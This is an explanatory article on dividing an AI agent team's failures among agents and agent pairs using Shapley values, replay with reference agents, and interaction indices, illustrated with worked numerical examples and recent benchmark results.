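# Dividing an AI agent team's failure among its agents and agent pairs with Shapley values

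## What does it mean to divide a team's failure among its agents?

An agent team is a group of AI agents, usually language models with their own roles and tools, that work on one task and exchange messages. One agent might plan the work while another searches the web and a third writes code. The software that runs them keeps a run log of every message, tool call and result in order. When the team returns a wrong answer, its developer has this log and wants to know which agent needs repair. Dividing the failure among the agents means calculating how much of it each agent accounts for. The developer runs the task many times, each time swapping a different subset of the agents for other versions, and calculates each agent's share from the failure rates. A common rule for calculating the shares is the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of how players can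 share what they produce jointly.

### Reading the log

Developers have mostly looked for the faulty agent by reading the log themselves. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could find it for them. They built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 logs of failed runs by 127 agent teams. An algorithm assembled 126 of those teams, each for a single question, and their logs average about nine steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and average about 52 steps. Three human experts divided the logs among themselves and labelled each with the agent most responsible for the failure, the step at which that agent went wrong, and the reason.

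The experts looked for what Zhang and colleagues call the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction, with the later steps adjusted to match, would have turned the failure into a success. They decided what would have happened by judgement and discussion, without rerunning the teams. The work took them about 84 hours, and each expert was at first unsure of between 15% and 30% of the labels.

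GPT-4o then read the same logs under several procedures. It named the right agent most often when it saw the whole log at once (53.5%) and the right step most often when it went through the log one step at a time (14.2%). Both figures are averages over the two groups of logs, with and without the correct answer to the task in the prompt. Choosing a step at random would have scored only slightly lower, at 11.6% on the same average.

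Newer models and methods score well above the 14% that *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) still quotes as the state of the art. For the short logs, the best step-level result found in a search of 2026 papers is 55.2%, from *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026). Claude Opus 5 first turned the log into a graph of which steps reused the output of which earlier steps, then followed the graph backwards from the wrong answer. The comparable figure from 2025, also without the correct answer in the prompt, was 16.6%. On the long Magentic-One logs, the graph method reached 29.3%. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports 32.8% on those logs, and its method named the right agent 74% of the time. The highest step-level figure for the long logs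 is 36.2%, from *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026), which reran an older method with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gave it the correct answers. On a different benchmark, with runs averaging 156 steps and no answers given, the best method in the *CoLFA* comparison found the exact step 23.6% of the time.

Log reading has improved a lot, though it gets worse as logs get longer. It is less clear how much these percentages mean. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, collected failures of a single agent that served simulated airline and retail customers. A rule that always named the last step, without reading the log, matched the label in 67% to 96% of cases, because in most of these failures the agent gave up and the label marked the step where it did. When they replayed the runs, they could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596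 failures. On other data, several published methods kept a clear lead after Naagarajan and Streif subtracted what such blind rules score, so the progress is real, but raw accuracy figures should be reported with that comparison. The origin of the errors matters too. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, trained a method on runs from a benchmark where researchers had planted one error per run, and it found 91% of the errors in other runs from that benchmark. On the Magentic-One logs, where the errors arose naturally, a version trained on separate data found 33%.

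*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) points out that someone reading a finished transcript cannot tell a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. Even a better reader would have this problem. An agent may make a bad mistake that the rest of the team would have recovered from anyway. The accuracy scores on Who&When don't resolve this, because they measure agreement with experts who were also reading transcripts. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports substantial disagreement among human annotators about which step led to the failure, and similar disagreement among repeated answers from one model. It concludes that a failure can have several plausible attributions rather than a single root cause.

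Who&When also limits each label to one agent and one step. Suppose a run fails only because two agents each made a mistake, and correcting either mistake would have saved it. Both mistakes are decisive under the benchmark's definition, but the label names only the earlier one, so a method with a perfect score would miss the other.

### Changing one agent at a time

The alternative is to replace an agent and see whether the failure goes away. The deployed agent is the version that took part in the failed run, and the reference agent is the version that takes its place. The reference agent might be, for example, an earlier release or a stronger model, and the choice affects the answer. A replay restores the starting state and runs the task again with a chosen mix of deployed and reference agents.

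A language model's predictions are too unreliable to replace running the replay, though they would take less computation. *Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) removed agents from teams that had to plan in a Minecraft-like environment, ran the reduced teams, and compared the results with a model's predictions. The predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because the model predicted success where the reduced team failed. GPT-5.4 predicted no better than the smaller GPT-5-mini.

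In the simplest experiment, leave-one-out, we replace one agent in the deployed team, keep the others unchanged, and measure how far the failure rate drops. This works well when only one agent is faulty, but when two are, it can badly overstate or understate an agent's contribution to the failure.

A researcher and an analyst together prepare a sales report. The deployed researcher passes on figures in thousands of dollars without stating the unit, and the deployed analyst reads them as plain dollars. A reference researcher would state the unit, and a reference analyst would ask for it. The report is wrong only when both deployed agents are present, so replacing either one with its reference version lowers the failure rate from 1 to 0. Each agent's leave-one-out effect is therefore 1, and the effects sum to 2 although there was only one failure. Shah describes this double counting for two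 steps of a single agent's run.

Suppose instead that the researcher fetched the table for the wrong year and the analyst made an arithmetic error, and that either fault alone is enough to spoil the report. Swapping only one agent doesn't fix the report because the other agent's fault remains, so both effects are 0. A developer who tested the agents one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither contributed to the failure.

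Putting one deployed agent at a time into a team of reference agents doesn't help, because it reverses the errors. The unit mix-up now gives 0 and 0, and the pair of independent faults gives 1 and 1. An agent's effect on the failure rate depends on its teammates, and each of these experiments tests each agent with only one set of teammates.

### The failure game and the Shapley value

We can avoid this problem by trying every set of agents. Let N be the set of all n agents in the team. In a given replay, the agents in a subset S, called a coalition, are deployed versions, and the rest are reference versions. Let f(S) be the probability that this mixed team fails. A fixed rule, the outcome measure, determines whether a finished run counts as a failure. The function f, which has one value for each of the 2ⁿ coalitions, is called the failure game. The leave-one-out effect of agent i is f(N)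 − f(N without i).

Suppose a team has three agents. The researcher and the analyst have the unit problem described above, and a checker reads the draft before it goes out. The reference checker catches some unit mix-ups, while the deployed checker rarely does. The deployed researcher also sometimes picks a wrong source, regardless of which other agents are on the team.

| Deployed agents (all others are reference versions) | Failure rate f(S) |
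|---|---|
| none | 0.10 |
| researcher | 0.20 |
| analyst | 0.10 |
| checker | 0.10 |
| researcher and analyst | 0.60 |
| researcher and checker | 0.20 |
| analyst and checker | 0.10 |
| all three | 0.90 |

The deployed team fails 90% of the time and the all-reference team fails 10% of the time, so the rise to divide is 0.80. Leave-one-out assigns 0.80 to the researcher, 0.70 to the analyst and 0.30 to the checker, for a total of 1.80.

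An agent's Shapley value is the average change in the failure rate when that agent enters the team, taken over every possible order of entry. Each order starts with the all-reference team and swaps in the deployed agents one at a time until the whole deployed team is in place. Three agents can enter in six orders. The researcher adds 0.10 to the failure rate in both orders where it enters first, and 0.10 again when it follows only the checker. It adds 0.50 when it follows only the analyst, and 0.80 in both orders where it enters last. These six changes average 0.40, which is the researcher's Shapley value. The same procedure gives the analyst 0.30 and the checker 0.10, and the shares now sum to exactly 0.80.

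In general, the Shapley value of agent i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of agents in S. The second bracket is the agent's marginal effect, the change in the failure rate when it joins S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S enter before i. With three agents it equals 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one, and 1/3 for the coalition of the two others.

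Published versions define S differently. Shah applies the same idea to the steps of one agent's run, keeping the steps in S as they were and having the agent decide the others again. Lu and colleagues use S for the swapped agents rather than those still in their original form. If the outcome measure is the same and Shapley weights are used, this only reverses the sign of every value.

The Shapley value gives each agent 1/2 in both two-agent cases. In the unit mix-up, the agent that enters last adds 1, while in the case with two independent faults, the agent that enters first adds 1. Each agent enters first in one order and last in the other, so its average is 1/2. Unlike leave-one-out scores, these shares add up to the correct total in both cases. But they are the same for both cases, even though the two need different repairs. Distinguishing the cases requires another number for each pair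 of agents, called the pair term.

Leave-one-out can still be useful. In the three-agent example it ranks the agents in the same order as the Shapley value, and Lu and colleagues found that in real teams it identified the most important agents about as well as methods that try many coalitions. It may be enough for a developer who only wants to know which agent to look at first. But it doesn't divide a total into shares, and it can miss faults that mask each other.

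### Why this rule and not another

There are many other ways to split 0.80 among three agents. The argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule to satisfy every property on a short list. Lloyd Shapley first proved this in *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953), and H. Peyton Young proved another version in *Monotonic Solutions of Cooperative Games* (1985). Each property is an assumption about failure that one could reject.

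The shares sum to f(N) − f(∅), the failure rate of the full deployed team minus that of the all-reference team. This division attributes the whole increase to the agents. It leaves out failures the reference team would also have had, such as the 10% in the example, whether a hard task or a broken tool caused them.

Two agents get equal shares if, for every coalition that contains neither of them, adding one would change the failure rate by the same amount as adding the other. This assumes that only effects on the failure rate matter, so if an agent that gives orders and one that follows them have the same effects, they get the same share.

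If an agent doesn't change the failure rate of any coalition it joins, it gets no share of the failure. Under this assumption, a mistake that makes no difference in any coalition is not part of the failure, however bad it looks in the log.

Shapley's proof also required that shares add across games. If a developer counts wrong answers and timeouts separately, and no run can be both, then an agent's share of the wrong answers plus its share of the timeouts must equal its share of the two together. Young replaced this requirement with one that is easier to interpret here, that an agent's share depends only on its own marginal effects. If those effects are the same in two failure games, the agent's share is the same in both. The rule about agents without effect then follows, because such an agent has the same marginal effects, all zero, as it would in a game where no swap changes the failure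 rate. In that game, all agents have equal shares that sum to zero, so each share is zero.

Young's condition assumes that the failure rates contain all the relevant evidence about an agent, including rates from mixed teams that nobody deployed. In the example, about a fifth of the researcher's value (0.08 of 0.40) comes from its effect when it joins the deployed analyst and a reference checker, a team that has never handled a real task.

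## How is the replay with swapped agents carried out?

Consider a team that writes small programs. A planner turns each request into a plan, a coder writes the program, and a tester runs it and reports errors to the coder. The deployed team fails 80% of the time and a team of reference agents fails 10% of the time, which leaves a difference of 0.70 to divide. The developer first decides what counts as a failure and which reference agents to use. They then run every combination of deployed and reference agents several times, restoring the same starting state before each run. Finally, they score the results and compute the Shapley values.

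### Choosing the outcome measure

For the coding team, the outcome measure could be 1 if the program fails any hidden test and 0 if it passes them all. Lu and colleagues graded their coding teams on hidden tests and their office-work teams on the final state of the databases. The outcome measure can also be an amount, such as how much text the models processed. In *CausalLoss-Fin*, Sharma (2026) scored simulated payment agents by how much money the merchant lost.

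Shah recommends fixed rules over a language model's judgement, because a judge model adds its own errors. Random errors make the failure rates less precise. A consistent bias is worse, since more runs don't remove it. If the judge prefers long answers, for example, an agent that writes at length will get too small a share of the failure.

Even with perfect scoring, the shares depend on which outcome the developer measures. Lu and colleagues showed this with MDTeamGPT, a team of agents that simulates a medical consultation. A triage agent assigns the case to specialists, who discuss it for up to six rounds while a lead physician summarises. A safety reviewer checks the final advice, and a second reviewer stores the specialists' reasoning for later cases. Lu and colleagues started with every agent on GPT-5-mini, switched one agent at a time to Qwen 3.5 27B, and measured diagnostic accuracy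 on 100 medical exam questions and ethical reasoning on 200 other questions.

The agents' ranking by effect on accuracy was nearly the reverse of their ranking by effect on ethics. Switching the specialists' model lowered accuracy slightly but raised the ethics score by 0.06, more than switching any other agent's model did. Switching the safety reviewer's model lowered accuracy by 0.01 and ethics by 0.08. Lu and colleagues then switched the models of the specialists, the triage agent and the reviewer that stores reasoning all at once, because their original models hurt ethics and did little for accuracy. Accuracy stayed the same and the ethics score rose by 0.04, less than when only the specialists' model was switched, so the effects of the separate switches were not additive.

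These are leave-one-out effects, not Shapley values, and some are tiny. An accuracy change of 0.01 is one question in 100, so chance could explain part of the accuracy ranking. The accuracy and ethics scores also come from different questions, so the reversal may partly reflect the questions rather than the measure. Scoring the same answers for both accuracy and ethics would separate these explanations. Still, a developer who wants to repair a team should compute shares for each outcome they care about, because replacing an agent may improve one outcome and worsen another.

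### One failed run or a kind of task

A developer usually starts with one failed run and wants to know why it failed, but the failure game explains why the team fails at a certain rate on a task or kind of task. Lu and colleagues define a coalition's value as an average over both tasks and random variation between runs. This average can hide differences between failures. If the planner causes every failure on one type of request and the coder causes every failure on another, both get a share, although each failure has only one source.

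Statisticians call this the difference between the effects of causes and the causes of effects. An average effect is enough to predict what a swap will do, but *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) explains that it is not enough to establish what caused a past outcome. *New bounds for the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (Murtas, Dawid and Musio, 2017) gives the example of Ann, who took a drug and died. Even the best experimental data on the drug usually give only a range for the probability that it caused her death.

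The same holds for the coding team, which fails in 80 of 100 runs with its deployed planner and in 30 of 100 with a reference planner. These rates don't determine how many of the 80 failures the reference planner would have prevented. If the 30 remaining failures would have happened with either planner, the swap would have prevented 50 of the 80, or 62.5%. But the reference planner may also spoil some runs that the deployed planner gets right. At most 20 of the 30 failures can be of this kind, because the deployed team succeeds only 20 times. If 20 are, only 10 of the original failures would have happened anyway, and the swap would have prevented 70 of the 80, or 87.5%. Nobody can run the same occasion with both planners, so we can't tell from the data which case is true.

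*From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) gives the general formula. If the team fails at rate a with the deployed agent and at rate b after the swap, then the probability that the swap would have prevented a given failure satisfies

max(0, 1 − b/a) ≤ probability ≤ min(1, (1 − b)/a).

With a reference coder, the coding team fails 15% of the time, so the range for the coder is 81% to 100%. With a reference tester, it fails 70% of the time, so the range for the tester is 12.5% to 37.5%. These ranges are for a typical failed run. If the developer knows this run was unusual, they need failure rates for runs like it.

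The developer can get closer to the single run by replaying the exact task that failed, or by starting from the middle of the run. Shah's software restores the agent's full context at a chosen step and can switch the model from there on. In a fully deterministic system, replay can show exactly how a swap would have changed the run. Sharma's simulated payment cases depend only on the case, the random seed, the agent's program and the delivery schedule of the messages, so two runs can differ only in one repaired message. Such exact comparisons are rarely possible with language-model teams. Shah found that a model on a local machine can repeat a run exactly with a fixed seed, but once a swapped agent writes a different message, the later agents respond to a different conversation, and it is hard to give them the same random draws. For such teams, replay gives failure rates, and a claim about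 one run should include a range.

### Choosing reference agents and restoring the starting state

The developer chooses one reference version of each agent before the runs and uses that same version in every coalition. In *CO-GRAFT* (2026), which examines what a search agent learned from training, the reference is the same model before training.

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, used a more demanding reference. For each subset of agents, they computed the behaviour that would work best alongside the unchanged agents and measured how much reward the team gained. An agent's replacement could therefore differ from one subset to the next. This computation is possible in a small simulation with known rules, but a developer cannot compute the best possible language-model agent for each set of teammates.

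Each run must also start from the same state. If the deployed coder leaves a half-finished program in the working folder, the next coalition may build on it, and that coalition's failure rate will then partly reflect the earlier run. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that can undo such changes. After every step, the system saves a copy of the working folder in a separate git repository (a version history of files). To return to an earlier state, it deletes files the agent has since created and restores those the agent has modified or deleted. It restores only the files it tracks in that folder, so changes elsewhere on the machine would remain.

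The state to restore includes memory as well as files, since an agent may keep a program running that holds data in memory and has files open. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that files and memory have to be restored to the same moment, because otherwise the restored program works with files that have changed since then. A fresh copy of the whole machine image is usually enough for replays that begin at the start of the task. Restoring memory matters when the replay starts partway through.

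Databases on other servers need separate treatment because, as *Planarian* (2026) notes, some systems for saving an agent's state leave out remote data. Its own system can connect to database services that create branches, separate versions of a database that each run can change without affecting the others.

Some actions, such as emailing a customer or issuing a refund, can't be undone. Shah therefore uses mocked tools, which imitate a tool's behavior without acting on the real world. When agents are swapped, a mocked tool has to be a working simulation rather than a recording of earlier answers, because a reference agent may make a request that the deployed agent never made. Lu and colleagues used benchmarks that provide such simulations. Their office teams worked in a sandbox with five databases and 26 tools, and their research teams searched a fixed collection of 100,195 documents instead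 of the live web.

Restoring the state also keeps faults outside the agents the same in every coalition, which affects who gets a share. In Sharma's opening example, an agent checks a customer's payment, finds it still pending and closes the case. The payment had gone through four minutes earlier, but the message about it got lost. A method that can change only the agent's actions cannot identify the lost message as the cause. In 365 simulated cases where message faults had caused the loss, such a method attributed the loss to the agent every time, for a total of $114,383.40. Sharma acknowledges that this error follows from the method's design. The simulated agents were fixed programs, not language models, and the dollar figure would differ in other settings.

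In the failure game, no agent gets a share for a lost message that would have made the reference agents fail too. But if the reference agent would have checked the payment again and the deployed agent didn't, the deployed agent gets the share, even though a working message system would also have prevented the failure. To measure the message's share, a developer can include it as another player, lost in some replays and delivered in others. Sharma used Shapley values in this way to divide the losses among individual messages.

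### Running and scoring the coalitions

The developer runs all eight coalitions on the same tasks. The agents' outputs vary from run to run, so one run per task is not enough for a reliable failure rate. Lu and colleagues used 100 tasks and ran each configuration three times. *CO-GRAFT* divides its search agent's work into four roles and scores all 16 combinations of trained and untrained versions by how often the answer exactly matches the correct one.

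Shapley values can be uncertain even when every coalition is tested. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026) tested all eight combinations of three modules in an agent, using six random seeds for each, so it didn't need to sample orders. But each combination's score was still an estimate from six runs, which made the Shapley values uncertain too.

### Effects through other agents

When the reference planner replaces the original, the coder stays the same but reads a different plan, so it writes a different program and the tester finds different errors. The change in the failure rate includes the effects of these later changes, so it measures the planner's total effect on the team. This is the right quantity for a developer deciding whether to replace the planner, because the other agents would react the same way to a real replacement. The total effect doesn't show whether the plan was bad or the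 coder mishandled a reasonable plan.

Shah found a related problem within a single agent's run. If the agent makes a new decision at an early, harmless step, it also makes new decisions at every later step, including the one that caused the failure, so the early step appears to matter. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which a new decision still clearly changes the outcome.

An effect that runs through another agent can be misleading. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI that recommends treatments for sepsis and a clinician who can override it. A different recommendation might have saved the patient only because the clinician would have reacted to it differently, not because the treatment was better. To measure this part of the effect, the paper compares three versions of events. The first is what really happened. In the second,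 the AI makes the other recommendation. In the third, the AI acts as it did in the first version, but the clinician acts as they would have in the second. The effect through the clinician is the difference in outcome between the third version and the first.

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) extend this to a full division of the effect in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*. In one simulated case, the treatment failed, but it would have succeeded with a probability of 82% if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given a drug that raises blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation. To split this effect, the researchers keep the original treatment at step 10 but let the clinician and the AI act afterwards as they would have after the change. The probability of success is then about 37%, so 45.6% of the total effect runs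 through the agents' later decisions. The remaining 54.4% runs through the patient's condition.

Shapley values then divide the agents' part between the clinician and the AI, and in this case the AI's later decisions get more of it. Adding the two separate effects would not work, because their sum differed from the joint effect by as much as 95% across 8,728 alternative actions in failed treatments.

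These Shapley values come from tracing how one changed action affects the outcome, while those in the failure game measure the effect of replacing an agent. In another experiment, a language model planned deliveries for two agents that moved objects around a grid. Triantafyllou and colleagues forced one of these agents to pick up a different object, and the planner changed its instructions in response. Yet the planner got a share of zero, because it could not move anything itself and the other agents' later actions already included their response to its instructions. In the failure game, the coding team's planner gets a share for whatever its plans lead the coder to do.

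Tracing the route also requires stronger assumptions. Different causal models can fit the same observed runs but give different answers about what would have happened in one of those runs, just as the failure rates left a range for a single failed run. Triantafyllou and colleagues get a single answer by assuming that the random influences on different events are independent and that each pushes the outcome in a consistent direction. They acknowledge that such assumptions often fail in practice. The developer can measure the total effects in the failure game without a causal model by running the mixed teams and counting the failures.

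### Computing the shares

For the coding team, the replays give these failure rates:

| Deployed agents (all others are reference versions) | Failure rate f(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0.10 |
| planner | 0.10 |
| coder | 0.20 |
| tester | 0.15 |
| planner and coder | 0.70 |
| planner and tester | 0.15 |
| coder and tester | 0.30 |
| all three | 0.80 |

The deployed planner can join four coalitions: the one with no deployed agents, the coder alone, the tester alone, or both. With the Shapley weights for three agents, its value is

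φ(planner) = 1/3 × (0.10 − 0.10) + 1/6 × (0.70 − 0.20) + 1/6 × (0.15 − 0.15) + 1/3 × (0.80 − 0.30)

= 0 + 0.083 + 0 + 0.167 = 0.25.

The same calculation gives the coder 0.375 and the tester 0.075, and the three values sum to 0.70. Leave-one-out would give 0.50, 0.65 and 0.10, which sum to 1.25.

Sometimes an agent's Shapley value is close to the effect it has alone. For one of the models in *CO-GRAFT*, training only the reasoning role raised the score by 18.8 points, and that role's Shapley value was 20.6. The planner, by contrast, has no effect alone. When it is the only deployed agent, the team fails 10% of the time, the same as the all-reference team, and adding it to the deployed tester doesn't change the failure rate either. But its Shapley value is 0.25, more than a third of the 0.70 increase in the failure rate.

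## What do pair terms show that per-agent values hide?

The coding team's planner gets its whole Shapley value of 0.25 from teams that include the deployed coder, where it raises the failure rate by 0.50. A planner that caused 25 extra failures in every 100 runs, regardless of its teammates, would have the same value, but the developer would have to repair it differently. The pair term distinguishes these planners because it measures two agents' joint effect on failure minus the sum of their separate effects.

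### Equal shares, different repairs

In a team of two agents, the pair term is

f(both) − f(first agent only) − f(second agent only) + f(neither).

We have already seen two ways the researcher and the analyst can spoil a sales report. The unit mix-up requires both deployed agents. In the other case, the report has both the wrong year and an arithmetic error, and either fault is enough to spoil it. Now suppose half the reports cover foreign branches and half cover domestic ones. The deployed researcher spoils every foreign report, and the deployed analyst spoils every domestic one.

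| Deployed agents | Unit mix-up | Wrong year and arithmetic error | Errors on different reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| researcher | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| analyst | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of each agent** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Pair term** | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The unit mix-up is a coupling fault, a failure that occurs only when two particular deployed agents work together, so it disappears when the developer swaps either one. The developer can repair whichever agent is easier to fix, and repairing both has no further benefit.

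In the example with the wrong year and the arithmetic error, the developer has to repair both agents and keep the first repair even though it removes no failures by itself. When the errors fall on different reports, each repair removes half of the failures, and the order of the repairs doesn't matter.

A negative pair term can also mean that one agent makes up for another's errors. Suppose an all-reference team never fails. Deploying only the coder raises the failure rate to 0.4, deploying only the tester raises it to 0.1, and deploying both raises it to 0.2. The pair term is −0.3. The deployed tester catches this coder's errors better than the reference tester does, so switching to the reference tester would double the failure rate. The developer should therefore look at the failure rates before acting on a negative pair term.

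In a two-agent team, an agent's leave-one-out effect equals its Shapley value plus half the pair term. This is why leave-one-out gave each agent 1 in the unit mix-up and 0 when either fault alone was enough to cause the failure.

### The pair term in a larger team

With more than two agents, the joint effect of two of them may depend on who else is deployed, so the pair term has to be an average. The usual choice is the Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens set out for groups of any size in *An Axiomatic Approach to the Concept of Interaction among Players in Cooperative Games* (1999). For agents i and j it is

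I(i, j) = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i, j}) − f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S ∪ {j}) + f(S) ],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that contain neither i nor j. The second bracket is the two-agent calculation from above, carried out while the agents in S are also deployed. The weights in the first bracket come from a random order, as Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, explain. We fuse i and j into one artificial player, put all the players in random order, and let S be the players that come before the fused one.

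In a team of three, only one other agent remains, and the index is the plain average of the result without it and the result with it. For the coding team's planner and coder, the two results are

without the tester: 0.70 − 0.10 − 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.50

with the tester: 0.80 − 0.15 − 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.50.

Their pair term is therefore 0.50. The same calculation gives 0 for the planner-tester pair and 0.05 for the coder-tester pair.

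The index is also the difference between the planner's Shapley value when the coder is always the deployed one and its value when the coder is always the reference one. The planner's value is 0.50 with the deployed coder and 0 with the reference coder.

We can also trace where the planner's 0.25 comes from. The dividend of a group, named after the economist John Harsanyi, is the part of f that belongs to that group and to none of its smaller subgroups:

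a(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · f(T), summed over all T contained in S.

For a single agent, the dividend is its effect when it joins the all-reference team. For a pair, it is the two-agent calculation with every other agent a reference version. Adding up the dividends of all the groups within a coalition, including the dividend f(∅) of the empty group, gives back that coalition's failure rate. The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the members of its group. For the coding team this gives the following split, with all other dividends equal to zero:

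| Group | Dividend | Planner's part | Coder's part | Tester's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coder | 0.10 | | 0.10 | |
| tester | 0.05 | | | 0.05 |
| planner and coder | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | |
| coder and tester | 0.05 | | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| **Total** | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.075 |

The planner's whole share is half of the planner-coder pair's dividend, and two thirds of the coder's share comes from the same dividend. The planner might, for instance, leave out the required output format, which the reference coder would look up and the deployed coder guesses.

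The pair term changes which agents the developer should repair. Swapping the coder lowers the failure rate from 0.80 to 0.15, and swapping the planner as well leaves it at 0.15. A developer going by the Shapley values alone might still repair the planner after the coder. If the coder is hard to change, swapping only the planner lowers the rate to 0.30.

### Counting failures or successes

Published studies differ in what they count, and the sign of a pair term depends on it. We can see this by computing the unit mix-up in four ways:

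| Agents in S | Outcome measure | Shapley value of each agent | Pair term |
|---|---|---|---|
| deployed | failure | +0.5 | +1 |
| swapped | failure | −0.5 | +1 |
| deployed | success | −0.5 | −1 |
| swapped | success | +0.5 | −1 |

If S stands for the swapped agents instead of the unswapped ones, the Shapley values change sign but the pair term does not, because its two sign changes cancel out. Measuring success instead of failure changes the sign of both.

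The last row is easy to misread. A developer who swaps agents and counts the failures avoided gets the same Shapley values as one who adds deployed agents and counts failures, but their pair terms have opposite signs, which the Shapley values don't show. For the developer who swaps agents, a pair term of −1 means that the second repair adds nothing to the first, as we should expect of a coupling fault.

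### A pair term of zero doesn't mean independence

Suppose the coder spoils 40% of runs, the tester independently spoils 50%, and nothing else goes wrong. A run succeeds only if neither agent spoils it, which happens 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the time. The failure rate is therefore 0.70, and the pair term is 0.70 − 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.20. It is negative only because runs with both faults count once in the failure rate but are subtracted twice.

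When faults are independent, the success rates multiply, so their logarithms add. A developer who wants zero to mean independence can therefore replace f(S) in the formula with ln(1 − f(S)), the logarithm of the success rate. In this example, ln 0.3 − ln 0.6 − ln 0.5 + ln 1 = 0. A negative result now means that the two agents together fail more often than they would if their faults were independent.

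The logarithmic scale also has drawbacks. A coalition that fails in every run has a success rate of zero, which has no logarithm, so the calculation is impossible for the unit mix-up. Shapley values on this scale also no longer divide the rise in the failure rate. Changing the scale can also create or remove interactions among three agents. In the coding team, the joint effect of the coder and tester on the probability scale is 0.05 with either the reference or the deployed planner, but on the logarithmic scale it is −0.08 with the reference planner and −0.35 with the deployed one.

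The pair term also depends on how much the sets of tasks that the two agents spoil overlap. If each agent spoils half of the tasks, the pair term is −0.5 when they spoil the same half, −0.25 when their faults are unrelated, and 0 when they spoil opposite halves. These differences can arise even if the agents never exchange a message. A pair term measures how far the agents' combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, so the developer still has to read the runs, or change what passes between the agents, to find out whether one agent influenced the other.

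### What lies between the two agents

A large pair term identifies two agents, but the easiest thing to repair may be the format of their messages or the rule they follow when working together. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to find a route through a street map, with each seeing only part of the map. One copy listed the walls it could see but swapped the rows and columns. The other corrected some coordinates but never questioned the list of walls, so the route they agreed on was based on the wrong walls. The run might have succeeded with a better writer or reader of the list, or with a fixed rule for writing coordinates.

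Sun and colleagues also tested a repair of this kind on puzzles split between two copies of one model. They added four instructions to the agents' prompts: state only facts that one of the two views contains, ask the partner for missing facts, write down the combined information, and recompute the answer before accepting it. Without replacing a model, this raised the average score by 0.08 and closed about 38% (±14 percentage points) of the gap between the pair and a single agent with the whole puzzle.

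To measure the effect of a format or rule, the developer can make it a player, as Sharma did with lost messages. In the unit mix-up, suppose a reference format forces every figure to include its unit. The report is then wrong only if the researcher, the analyst and the format are all in their original versions. Each of the three gets a Shapley value of 1/3, and the pair term of the two agents falls from 1 to 0.5. The agents have not changed, but half of their apparent interaction depends on a format that neither of them chose.

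### When a failure needs three agents

The coding team has no dividend that belongs to all three agents, but the team that prepares the sales report does. Its deployed checker makes a difference only when the deployed researcher and the deployed analyst are both present to produce the mix-up. The team's dividends are 0.10 for the researcher alone, 0.40 for the researcher and analyst as a pair, and 0.30 for all three agents.

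The Shapley interaction index adds part of this 0.30 to every pair. A pair's index is its own dividend plus, for each larger group that contains the pair, that group's dividend divided by one less than the group's size. The researcher and the checker therefore get a pair term of 0.15, although they have no joint effect when the analyst is a reference version. A developer who looked only at the pair term might search for a fault in the messages between these two agents.

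Other indices handle the three-way part differently. Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed the Shapley-Taylor index because the Shapley interaction index doesn't divide a fixed total. If we report only single agents and pairs, the Shapley-Taylor index gives each agent its effect on the all-reference team and puts everything else into the pairs. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, start from prediction instead. They choose the numbers for single agents and pairs whose sums best fit the values of all coalitions, and require an exact fit for the empty and the full coalition. For the sales-report team, the results are:

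| Agent or group | Dividends | Shapley values and interaction index | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| researcher | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| analyst | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.05 |
| checker | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.05 |
| researcher and analyst | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| researcher and checker | 0 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| analyst and checker | 0 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| all three | 0.30 | – | – | – |
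| **Sum** | 0.80 | 1.65 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The Shapley values in the third column add up to 0.80 and include every interaction, so adding the pair terms to them would count interactions twice. Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap avoid this, but their numbers for single agents are not Shapley values. Faith-Shap gives the analyst and the checker −0.05 each, although neither ever lowers the failure rate of a team it joins. These negative numbers are corrections that improve the overall fit. The fit is still off by 0.05 for each of the six mixed teams, because single agents and pairs can't reproduce a three-way effect exactly.

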